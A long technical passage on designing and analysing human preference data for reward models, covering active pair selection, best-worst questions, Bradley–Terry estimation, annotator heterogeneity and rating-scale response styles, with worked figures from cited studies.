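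They also examined which products to put together in a set. With several weights to estimate, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and a D-optimal design chooses the sets that maximize its determinant. This shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. For surveys that asked only for the best product, a D-optimal design needed about 22% fewer people than random sets, by the paper's measure of average error. The extra picks therefore reduced the number of people needed by more than the better design did. The two improvements combine easily, because sets designed for best-only choices were almost as good for full rankings as sets designed specifically for rankings.

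The simulated people made their third pick as carefully as their first, but real people may not. In the obesity survey described earlier, where people also ranked sets of three, Huls and colleagues measured how precisely they could estimate the dollar value of a one-percentage-point reduction in obesity from each task. Asking for a second-best option cut the standard error from $0.59 to $0.49, equivalent to surveying 44% more people and close to the 50% in the simulation. But in the ranking task, adding the second choice raised the standard error slightly, from $0.48 to $0.51, and in the best-worst task, adding the worst picks raised it by nearly half.

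An extra answer cannot reduce the information if the model is right. The increases suggest that the model's assumption of the same weights for both choices was wrong, and the data had already rejected that assumption in all three tasks. These figures concern a single ratio in one survey, but they are a good reason to treat the simulated gains as what an extra pick can add when people apply the same standard throughout.

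### Letting a model choose the pairs

A developer who plans to collect pairs can use the same mathematics to decide which ones to show. In active learning, a model trained on the answers so far selects the next questions. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to reward models in this way. The last layer of a reward model is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies a list of features by a list of weights and adds up the results. If d is now the list of feature differences between two responses, the information matrix is

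the sum over all chosen pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the table of every feature difference multiplied by every other. The factor p(1 − p) favours pairs with uncertain answers, and d dᵀ favours pairs that differ a lot. The determinant adds a preference for variety. If every pair in a batch differed only in clarity, the answers would fix the weight on clarity and no other, and the determinant would be zero.

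Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting pairs, including two versions of the D-optimal rule. An entropy rule chose the pairs whose predicted answer was closest to 50/50, while a maximum-difference rule chose those with the widest predicted gap. (The paper calls the latter "Maxdiff", but it is unrelated to the maxdiff model of best-worst answers.) Another rule selected pairs for the variety of their features, without using the predicted answers. A Bayesian rule, BatchBALD, used the subtraction described above to select pairs whose answers would be unpredictable for reasons other than noise.

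They tested the rules on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three open language models. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, then used the rules to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates. They then retrained the reward model and checked how well it ordered 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good the response it ranked highest was.

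The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures, and their results varied less from run to run. They also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. A two-dimensional demonstration suggests why the simpler rules did worse. The entropy rule chose points with similar rewards. The maximum-difference rule kept comparing the extremes with many other points, which encouraged exploration, but the answers were often predictable. The researchers compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The D-optimal rule chose a varied set of points, including many anchors, and often compared several points with the same anchor.

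This is good evidence that neither the closest pairs nor those furthest apart make the best training set for a reward model. It is weaker evidence about how much human annotation a developer would save, because existing reward models supplied the labels. The method needs features that already capture what people care about, since it cannot seek variety in a quality that the features leave out. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made every rule more efficient, and the entropy rule gained the most. Such comparisons also improve connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link all the options.

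Where options share no features, close pairs should look better, because p(1 − p) is then all the information an answer gives about a gap. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, with the aim of marking student essays, where each essay has its own unknown quality. In their simulations, choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer recovered the ranking best when noise was low to moderate. At the highest noise level, it was better to look one step ahead and choose the comparison that would most increase the spread of the estimated qualities relative to their uncertainty. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips did little harm to the rankings.

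Active selection has its own drawback, because each answer influences which questions come next. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive marking can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Their method includes some randomly chosen pairs, which they need to prove that the estimates eventually settle on the true qualities.

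## Telling close items apart

An annotator who names A as best and D as worst doesn't tell us whether B is better than C. Under maxdiff, swapping the utilities of B and C does not change the probability of that answer, so a dataset builder must learn their order from other answers.

Repeating the same question can supply some of those answers. Under maxdiff, 55% of answers to the four-response question name B or C as best or worst, which puts the two in order. The table gives the Fisher information about the B–C gap when the other gaps are also unknown.

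| Question | Information per answer about the B–C gap | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 0.197 | 127 |
| Best and worst of B, C and D | 0.271 | 92 |
| Best and worst of A, B, C and D | 0.135 | 185 |
| The same four, with A moved to 5 and D to −5 | 0.006 | about 4,300 |
| A or B? A or C? (half the answers each) | 0.034 | 730 |

Repeating the question helps order B and C only if people sometimes pick one of them instead of A or D. With A at 5 and D at −5, 97% of answers name A as best and D as worst, so the builder would need thousands of answers to tell B and C apart. Annotation projects rarely collect even 185 answers per prompt, so the order of the middle responses mostly remains unknown.

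### Asking about the middle

The quickest remedy is a follow-up question asking which of B and C is better. The annotator has already read both, so answering takes little extra time.

The builder can also show B and C in a different set, such as B, C and D, which always puts those two in order. In the table, this set gives even more information than the direct question, but only because maxdiff treats the best and worst picks as separate judgments, each with its own noise. The set would add less if the annotator compared B and C once and used the result for both picks. In a survey with a fixed list of options, like the weekend destinations, two middling options can appear together in several sets, and either may be the best of a weak set or the worst of a strong one.

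The builder usually does not know which responses will end up in the middle, so active learning helps here too. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, studied a rule that always selects the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They proved that its estimates become as accurate as possible in the long run if the model is right and the first few questions give some information about every utility.

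### Going through a common opponent

If nobody has compared B with C, the builder can estimate their gap by comparing each with A. The B–C gap is the A–C gap minus the A–B gap, and the variances of the two estimates add. With n comparisons split evenly, the variance is

(1/0.197)/(n/2) + (1/0.105)/(n/2) = 29.2/n

Asking about B and C directly gives 5.1/n, so the indirect route takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons. Using more of those comparisons on the noisier A–C pair reduces this only to 5.6.

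Medical researchers face the same problem when trials have tested two drugs only against a third. According to *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, an indirect estimate needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be as precise, if all the trials are equally precise. Each of the two comparisons gets half the trials, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* puts the ratio at 4.5 when one comparison has twice as many trials as the other.

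For preferences, the ratio also depends on how far away the opponent is. An opponent halfway between B and C would lower it to 3.3, and one 5 units above B would raise it to about 220.

The calculation assumes that gaps add up, which can fail for similar options. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between anonymous answers from two language models. For each pair of models, they compared the gap in direct votes with the gap implied by votes against shared opponents. The two gaps agreed for unrelated models, but for versions of the same model the direct gap was typically 1.28 times the implied one. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct votes, not counting ties, while votes against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

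A likely reason is that similar models share many strengths and quirks, which cancel out in a direct comparison, so their few differences decide it. Extra votes against other opponents do not remove the bias in the indirect win rate. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, that rate stayed 2.5 percentage points off however many votes they added, while an estimate from about 260 direct votes had a typical error of 3 points.

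These results are about models averaged over many prompts. The same could well hold for two responses from one model to the same prompt, but the evidence is mixed. In a dataset of human judgments about summaries, gaps between responses from the same model were 1.17 times as large as expected, though the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

### Near-certain answers

Comparing B and C through a distant opponent works poorly because, as with A and D, near-certain answers give little information about the size of a gap. A win rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% implies 6.9, yet these rates differ by only nine answers in 1,000 comparisons. Near a 50% win rate, a difference of nine answers in 1,000 would change the implied gap by about 0.04.

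| Chance that the better response wins | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise | Logistic estimate if 5% of answers are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The third column uses Thurstone's normal noise, scaled to match the logistic model at a gap of 1. The last column shows what an analyst would estimate without knowing about the coin flips. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that a 5% rate of attention lapses in perception tests caps accuracy at 97.5%, even on the easiest items. The estimated gap then levels off at 3.7, however large the true gap is. All three columns nearly agree up to a gap of 2, so the noise model and the lapses matter little for close pairs.

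They matter a great deal when the analyst subtracts one large gap from another. Suppose B beats a weak opponent 99% of the time and C beats it 98% of the time. B should then beat C 67% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work through an example with these numbers. If a trained model learns 98.01% instead of 99% for the first win rate, its prediction for B against C drops to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for this last figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

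A few surprising answers can have a similar effect on a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. In a Bradley–Terry model, each answer influences a score in proportion to how unexpected it was. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss has 19 times as much influence as one win.

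One remedy is to give close pairs more weight. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, simulated rankings of ten options and broke them into pairs. In the first round of fitting, they weighted all pairs equally. In the second, they weighted each pair by 1/(gap + 4), using the gap between the two options estimated in the first round. With many rankings, the second round was more accurate.

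### When no finite estimate exists

If A beats D in all n comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of their gap g, because the probability of that result, σ(g)ⁿ, keeps rising as g grows. A would win every time in 38% of datasets with 20 comparisons of A and D, although the true gap is only 3. With three judgments per pair, even an adjacent pair has a 41% chance of a unanimous result.

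The estimated gap between two groups of items can also grow without limit. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other at least once, and so have C and D, but neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B. The A–B gap and the C–D gap then have finite estimates, but the gap between the two groups does not.

To see whether a dataset has this problem, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Zhao and Xia proved two conditions:

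- The best-fitting utilities are unique, apart from their overall level, if and only if the arrows link all the options when their directions are ignored.
- They are finite if and only if one can follow the arrows from any option to any other. This is strong connection. It means that however one splits the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

Fang and colleagues credit the strong-connection condition for ordinary pairs to a 1957 result by Ford. Zhao and Xia's version also covers weighted pairs taken from rankings. Strong connection depends on the answers people give, so a builder can make it likely but cannot guarantee it. When it fails, Butler and Whelan's procedure in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* still allows a complete analysis, in which some estimated win probabilities are exactly 0 or 1.

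If no comparison links two groups of items, even the order between the groups is unknown. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that more data within each group would not help. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that Chatbot Arena risks such a split when it retires models. In the paper's simulation, Bradley–Terry recovered the true ranking from dense comparisons but misplaced four models when comparisons were sparse.

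Analysts usually get a finite estimate by using a prior or a ridge penalty, which subtracts a term such as λg²/2 from the log-likelihood. The estimate then depends largely on the penalty. If A wins 20 comparisons out of 20, the estimated gap g is 2.1 with λ = 1, 3.9 with λ = 0.1 and 5.8 with λ = 0.01.

The same fix can mislead an analyst about the middle items in a best-worst set. If every annotator names A as best and D as worst, a penalized fit gives B and C exactly the same utility, even if B is far better than C.

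### Connectivity and accuracy

A reward model can predict the B–C gap without any comparison of B and C, if comparisons on other prompts have taught it the right features. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study when this works in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For any two reward functions that the model could learn, they take the average squared difference between the gaps the functions assign to the training pairs, and divide it by the variance of the difference between the functions' rewards on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is zero, two reward functions can assign the same gap to every training pair but different gaps between test responses.

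When each response has its own utility, connectivity depends only on how often each pair appears. It equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from those frequencies. For the four responses, this gives:

| Pairs shown, equally often | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six | 2.67 |
| All except B–C | 1.60 |
| A–B, A–C and A–D | 1.33 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.78 |
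| A–D only | 0 |

Adjacent pairs form a chain, so errors build up between A and D. Showing only the assigned extreme pair, A–D, gives zero because B and C never appear. "All except B–C" refers to the five pairs that the answer "A best, D worst" puts in order.

Pukdee and colleagues then prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. With high probability,

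accuracy ≥ P(true gap ≥ k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k makes the right-hand side largest. Complexity is higher for more flexible models and falls as the amount of data grows. The proof relies on the fact that an error smaller than the true gap cannot reverse the order. It gives up on all test pairs with gaps below k and then limits how many of the others can have errors of k or more.

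The gaps in the formula are those of the test pairs, so the formula is not a reason to train on pairs with wide gaps. The training pairs affect the bound through connectivity. The bound is uninformative for close test pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the model can tell B from C.

Stretching every gap does not necessarily strengthen the guarantee either. The complexity term includes a penalty factor of 1/(σ(2R)(1 − σ(2R))), where R is the largest absolute reward the model can give. Doubling all the rewards, so that R rises from 1.5 to 3, increases this factor from 22 to 405, or about 18 times, while k² grows only fourfold.

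Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 possible responses. When they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the trained model ordered more pairs correctly, especially with little data and among the closest pairs. Developers cannot space out people's real preferences this way, but the result supports the idea that small gaps between true rewards make responses hard to order.

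In another test, they varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity peaked at 3.97 when the rejected responses were slightly worse than average. It fell to 0.03 with very easy negatives (the worst responses) and to 0.006 with very hard ones (the best responses). Low connectivity reliably came with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure high accuracy.

This is weaker evidence against best-versus-worst pairs than it may seem, because the pairs at the easy extreme did not have wide gaps. To keep the target rewards fixed, the researchers had to change the preferred responses along with the rejected ones, so at that extreme both came mostly from the bottom of the quality order.

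They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
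| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller gaps, which suggests that covering the right kinds of comparison matters. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. PKU-SafeRLHF did about as well as HH-RLHF with roughly a quarter of the connectivity. The connectivity scores are also hard to interpret. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored only 0.0009 on its own test set, possibly because the measure takes the worst case over thousands of feature directions, so sampling noise in one of them can lower the score.

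## What each question shows when people disagree

So far, all annotators have shared one set of utilities, and their answers have differed only because of noise. But they may also want different things. For example, two populations might rank three responses, A, B and C. In the polarized population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common.

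| Question | Polarized population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Best of the three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |
| Best and worst of the three | "A best, C worst" 50%, "C best, A worst" 50% | All six answers, 17% each |

A dataset builder who collects pairs from anonymous people cannot tell the polarized population from the mixed one, however many pairs they collect. A reward model trained on those pairs would give all three responses the same score in both cases, even though B is a compromise that nobody in the polarized population ranks first or last. A few best-worst answers would reveal this, because in the mixed population B would go unpicked as either best or worst in five straight answers only 0.4% of the time.

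Asking only for the best would also separate these two populations. The worst pick reveals something new only when there are at least four options.

### Counting what the answers fix

Suppose the builder asks about every subset of the options and gets unlimited answers from random people. The most the builder could learn is what share of people hold each ranking. Four options have 24 rankings whose shares add up to 100%, so 23 independent numbers describe the population completely. Each type of question fixes some of them:

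| Options | Pairs | Best only | Best and worst | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 49 | 85 | 119 |
| 6 | 15 | 129 | 289 | 719 |

Each pair fixes one number. Asking for the best of k options adds k − 1 more, which gives a total of (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n options. The count for best-worst answers is harder because answers about different subsets overlap. Mallahi-Karai and Salamat (2026), in *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope*, proved that it is

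n(n − 3)2ⁿ⁻² + n(n − 1)/2 − n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + n

The proof adds up what each subset of options contributes beyond the smaller ones. A pair contributes 1, a set of three contributes 2, and a larger set of k options contributes k(k − 2). With four options, there are six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four, so the total is 6 + 8 + 8 = 22.

A set of three contributes only 2 because the pairs have already fixed the rest, and the best picks alone are enough to supply those 2. The worst picks then follow by arithmetic. For example, the share of people who name B as worst of three is

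1 − P(B over A) − P(B over C) + P(B best of the three)

This gives zero in the polarized population and a third in the mixed one. In *Best and worst choices*, De Palma, Kilani and Laffond prove the general result that the number of people who name an option as worst is an alternating sum of best-choice counts over subsets.

Best-worst answers also show which best pick goes with which worst pick. Suppose everyone agrees that A and B are better than C and D. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. In all 11 subsets of two or more responses, each response is picked as best equally often in both populations, and the same is true for worst. But the people who like A best dislike D most in the first population and C most in the second. A builder can see this difference only if the same person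 makes both picks. For four responses, these pairings add five independent numbers, raising the total from 17 to 22.

### The missing number

Each of the 24 rankings is even or odd, depending on whether it is an even or odd number of swaps away from A, B, C, D. The number that best-worst answers don't reveal is the total share of the even rankings minus the total share of the odd ones.

The answer "A best, D worst" fits both A, B, C, D, which is even, and A, C, B, D, which is odd. Swapping the middle two options always turns an even ranking odd or an odd one even, so every best-worst answer about all four options fits one ranking of each kind. Answers about smaller sets also fit equal numbers of even and odd rankings. With three options, the answer fixes their order, and the fourth option can go in any of four places. Moving it one place is a single swap, so two of the four rankings are even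 and two are odd. A population spread equally over the 12 even rankings would therefore give the same best-worst answers, in the same proportions, as one spread equally over the 12 odd rankings, though they have no ranking in common.

This matters little in most realistic cases. Two populations with the same best-worst answers can differ only if every even ranking is more common in one of them by the same amount, and every odd ranking is less common by that amount. Shares cannot be negative, so if at least one even ranking and at least one odd ranking have a share of zero, the best-worst answers determine the share of every ranking. If people answered the running example according to Plackett–Luce, best-worst answers would determine each share to within 0.1 percentage points. Adding the follow-up question about the middle two would determine the shares exactly.

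The gap widens quickly with more options, to 34 missing numbers for five and 430 for six. The number of subsets also grows, from 11 for four options to 57 for six, and few builders would ask about them all. If they ask only about the full set of four, best-worst answers determine 11 numbers and best picks determine 3.

### Answers that no mixture of rankings explains

Some patterns of answers do not fit any population of rankings. Such a pattern would rule out all random-utility models, because utility plus noise of any shape produces a ranking each time someone looks at the options. Even choices involving the red and blue buses fit a random-utility model, since the noise in the two buses' utilities can be shared.

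Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, derived a family of conditions that the answers must meet. The simplest is that removing an option cannot make "A best, D worst" less common. Anyone who ranks A first and D last among all four also does so among A, B and D. If 45% gave that answer about all four and only 40% gave it about the three, no random-utility model would fit. Removing both B and C gives a second condition:

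P(A over D) − P(A best, D worst of A, B, D) − P(A best, D worst of A, C, D) + P(A best, D worst of all four) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the share of people who rank A above D with neither B nor C in between, so it cannot be negative.

Colonius first presented these conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Doignon then proved that they are not sufficient for four or more options, as Colonius (2024) reports in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*. Doignon's complete description for four options has 26 equations and 144 inequalities. The 11 subsets have 48 possible answers in total, so the 26 equations leave the 22 independent numbers counted above. In 2023, Doignon described the problem as still open for more than four options. Mallahi-Karai and Salamat have since determined how many independent numbers there are, but not which inequalities they must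 satisfy.

The equations require, among other things, that the same share of people prefer B to D in a direct comparison as in answers about B, C and D. The maxdiff model breaks this rule. With the running example's utilities, it puts B above D in 94% of answers about the three but in 98% of answers about the two alone, for which Bradley–Terry gives 88%. People who judge best and worst by different standards could break the rule too. A builder can check it by asking some annotators about pairs and others about sets of three, although a failure would not reveal the cause.

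### Finding hidden types of annotator

A developer may want to learn what different groups of annotators value, to train a model for each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when each person answers only once, the developer cannot learn this from pairs but can learn it from choices among three responses.

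In their analysis, each person has a list of weights, and the utility of a response is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose half the people have one list of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first group sees a gap of g between two responses, the second sees a gap of −g, and the share preferring the first response is

½σ(g) + ½σ(−g) = ½

If half of a population ranks the options one way and the other half ranks them in reverse, the votes on every pair split evenly, so a population with strong, opposite tastes looks like one with no tastes at all. Unequal groups partly cancel. If 60% have one ranking and 40% have the reverse, each pair splits 60–40, just as it would if 20% had the first ranking and 80% flipped coins.

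With a third response, the votes no longer cancel. Suppose three responses score 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature. People who do not care about the feature pick the middle response as best 33% of the time. If half the people give the feature a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1, that share falls to 24%. With weights of 3 and −3, it falls to 5%.

The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox, Kim and colleagues. With infinitely many people and one best pick from each, the distribution of weights is identifiable if:

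- each question offers at least three responses;
- the features of every response vary freely over a range that includes zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see;
- the distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails.

The third condition fails if people write their own prompts, because their interests affect both what they ask and what they like. The theorem also relies on the logit formula, under which any pattern that Gumbel noise cannot explain counts as a difference between people, and noisier people appear to have smaller weights. Pairs can also identify a person's weights, but only if that person judges at least as many suitably different pairs as there are features, and judges each pair often enough to estimate the choice probability. That is unrealistic for a reward model with thousands of features.

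Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO to find the types in practice. The developer chooses a number of types and starts with one copy of the language model for each. The algorithm estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given their answers. It then trains each copy with DPO, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type, and repeats both steps. For choices among three responses, it replaces DPO's logistic function with the logit formula for picking the best of three.

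The test used simulated people with three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each person answered one question about which phrase suited them best. For each personality, the table shows the accuracy of the trained model that suited it best.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, the opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, with types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
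| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results stayed far below those with known types. Accuracy for the third personality was slightly lower. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra information in a three-way choice. The experiment did not include worst picks, so it offers no direct evidence about best-worst answers.

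A second experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, each of whom judged 32 pairs. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers also combined the separate models into one, trying to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own ideal model. The combined model reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 in the poll data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality data.

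### What a split vote means

Even a complete list of ranking shares does not show whether different people hold the different rankings. In the polarized example, anonymous best-worst answers would look the same whether each person held one ranking or switched at random between A, B, C and C, B, A.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study this problem for pairs and add a third possibility, that people have no preference but the form makes them choose. They code an answer as +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for no preference, and define three quantities for each pair:

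- μ is the average answer across everyone.
- τ is the variance between people's own average answers, so it measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

They assume that people with no preference choose at random when forced. Anonymous forced choices then fix μ but neither of the others. Unless the vote is unanimous, many combinations fit equally well, as long as

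α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 50–50 vote could come from two firmly opposed camps (τ = 1), from people who all waver between the two responses (τ = 0 and α = 0) or from people who all have no preference (α = 1). An 80–20 vote is also ambiguous, since it could come from 60% who prefer the winner and 40% who have no preference and split their votes evenly.

The builder can measure τ by asking some people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the three-day test described earlier, people contradicted themselves on 32% of pairs. If two people had disagreed with each other on 40%, τ would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.32) = 0.16. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, which makes the estimate of τ too high. The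 builder can measure α by letting some annotators answer "no preference".

These measurements help a developer decide whether to average out the noise, train personalized models or ask a better question. But they need a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of making the right decision about a single pair, when τ and α are each 0.1 away from the point where the decision would change. The paper's guarantee covers the worst case and requires about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated ones and 1,000 that allow "no preference". In the paper's simulations, 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds usually led to the right decision, but that is still far more than most annotation projects collect.

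### Linking answers from the same person

An easier option is to record which person gave each answer, which lets the builder tell the two populations apart using only pairs. If each person compares B with both A and C, B wins exactly one of the two comparisons for everyone in the polarized population, but for only a third of people in the mixed one.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use linked answers to correct DPO. They argue that a single model for everyone should maximize the average reward across types of people, and prove that anonymous pairs cannot reveal which response has the highest average. In one of their examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries:

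| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but beats each of the others in 50.3% of direct comparisons, so DPO would favour it. Best-worst answers would reveal this problem because, under Plackett–Luce, people would name the medium summary as best only 22% of the time, compared with 39% for each of the others. The percentages for worst would be the same.

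With two answers from each person, a developer can estimate how much the gaps vary between people and partly correct DPO for that variation. To recover the average reward exactly, Shirali and colleagues have one person of every type judge each pair, and train only on pairs where all the types agree. In their example, the three types agree about the medium and short summaries only 9% of the time. When they agree, they choose the short one 73% of the time. This correctly favours the response with the higher average reward, but the developer must discard the other 91% of the comparisons. They prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that recovers the average must discard every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data, but the developer would need to know everyone's type and to train and store several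 models.

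## Rating habits, reliability and the missing zero

Annotators can seem to disagree even when they want the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben both have the utilities of the running example and rate the four responses from 1 to 7. Ana uses the whole scale, while Ben rates generously and avoids the ends.

| Response | Utility | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
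| C | −0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| D | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Ana and Ben differ only in response style, which is a person's habit in using a rating scale. Response style distorts results most when different people rate different responses. If Ana rates C and Ben rates D, D gets the higher score, although both prefer C. If both rate everything, their average ratings keep the right order but make the A–B gap one and a half times as wide as the B–C gap.

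A dataset builder can partly correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. Ana's and Ben's ratings of A become almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.4. But the correction cannot recover Ben's preference for B over C, because he gave both a 5. It also assumes that everyone saw equally good responses. If Ben saw better responses than Ana did, the correction would erase that difference.

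Strength labels have the same problem, because they are a short rating scale. If Ana says "much better" more readily than Ben, she can give a narrow gap a stronger label than he gives a wide one.

To name a best and a worst, Ana and Ben only need to rank the responses. Both will tend to answer "A best, D worst", even if they would have scored the responses differently. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* likewise notes that people cannot differ in how they use a response scale if there isn't one. A best-worst question also forces a choice. According to Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues, in *Experimental Measurement of Preferences in Health Care Using Best-Worst Scaling (BWS)*, people who face no trade-off when rating tend to call everything important.

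Response styles can differ widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed better when they compared pairs instead, but they still differed in how often they called ties. Some never did, while one did so in a quarter of comparisons. A best-worst question that forbids ties removes that difference, but people can still favour a position in the list.

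Strength labels seem to carry some information. In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". Under Bradley–Terry, those rates correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. But there were only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

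### Best-worst questions against rating scales

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) ran the best-known controlled comparison in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. They measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. Twenty crowdworkers rated each term from −4 to 4. For the best-worst version, they made twice as many random sets of four as there were terms, so each term appeared in eight sets. Ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each set. Both methods therefore used 20 annotations per term on the list, counting one answer about a set of four as one annotation.

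Nobody knows the true sentiment of a word, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured split-half reliability. They randomly split the annotations in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations. A value of 1 means both halves ranked the terms in the same order.

The reliability was 0.98 for best-worst questions and 0.95 for ratings, which means roughly 2% noise against 5%. Ratings would need about 2.6 times as many annotations to match the reliability of best-worst questions. The data showed a similar difference, with best-worst questions reaching 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

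The difference was largest for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst questions and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably differ little in sentiment, which lowers reliability under any method, but reliability fell far more with ratings. Individual workers also changed their rating in 37% of cases when they rated a term again minutes to days later.

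However, the test favours best-worst questions in one respect. Both halves used the same sets of four, so a mildly positive word whose eight sets happen to contain very positive words gets a low score in both. If all workers agreed perfectly on the order of the terms, split-half reliability would be 1, yet scores from a fresh random draw of eight sets per term would correlate with the first ones at only about 0.90. Ratings don't have this hidden error. Fitting a choice model would correct for most of it, because the model accounts for which terms each term was compared with, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad used counts.

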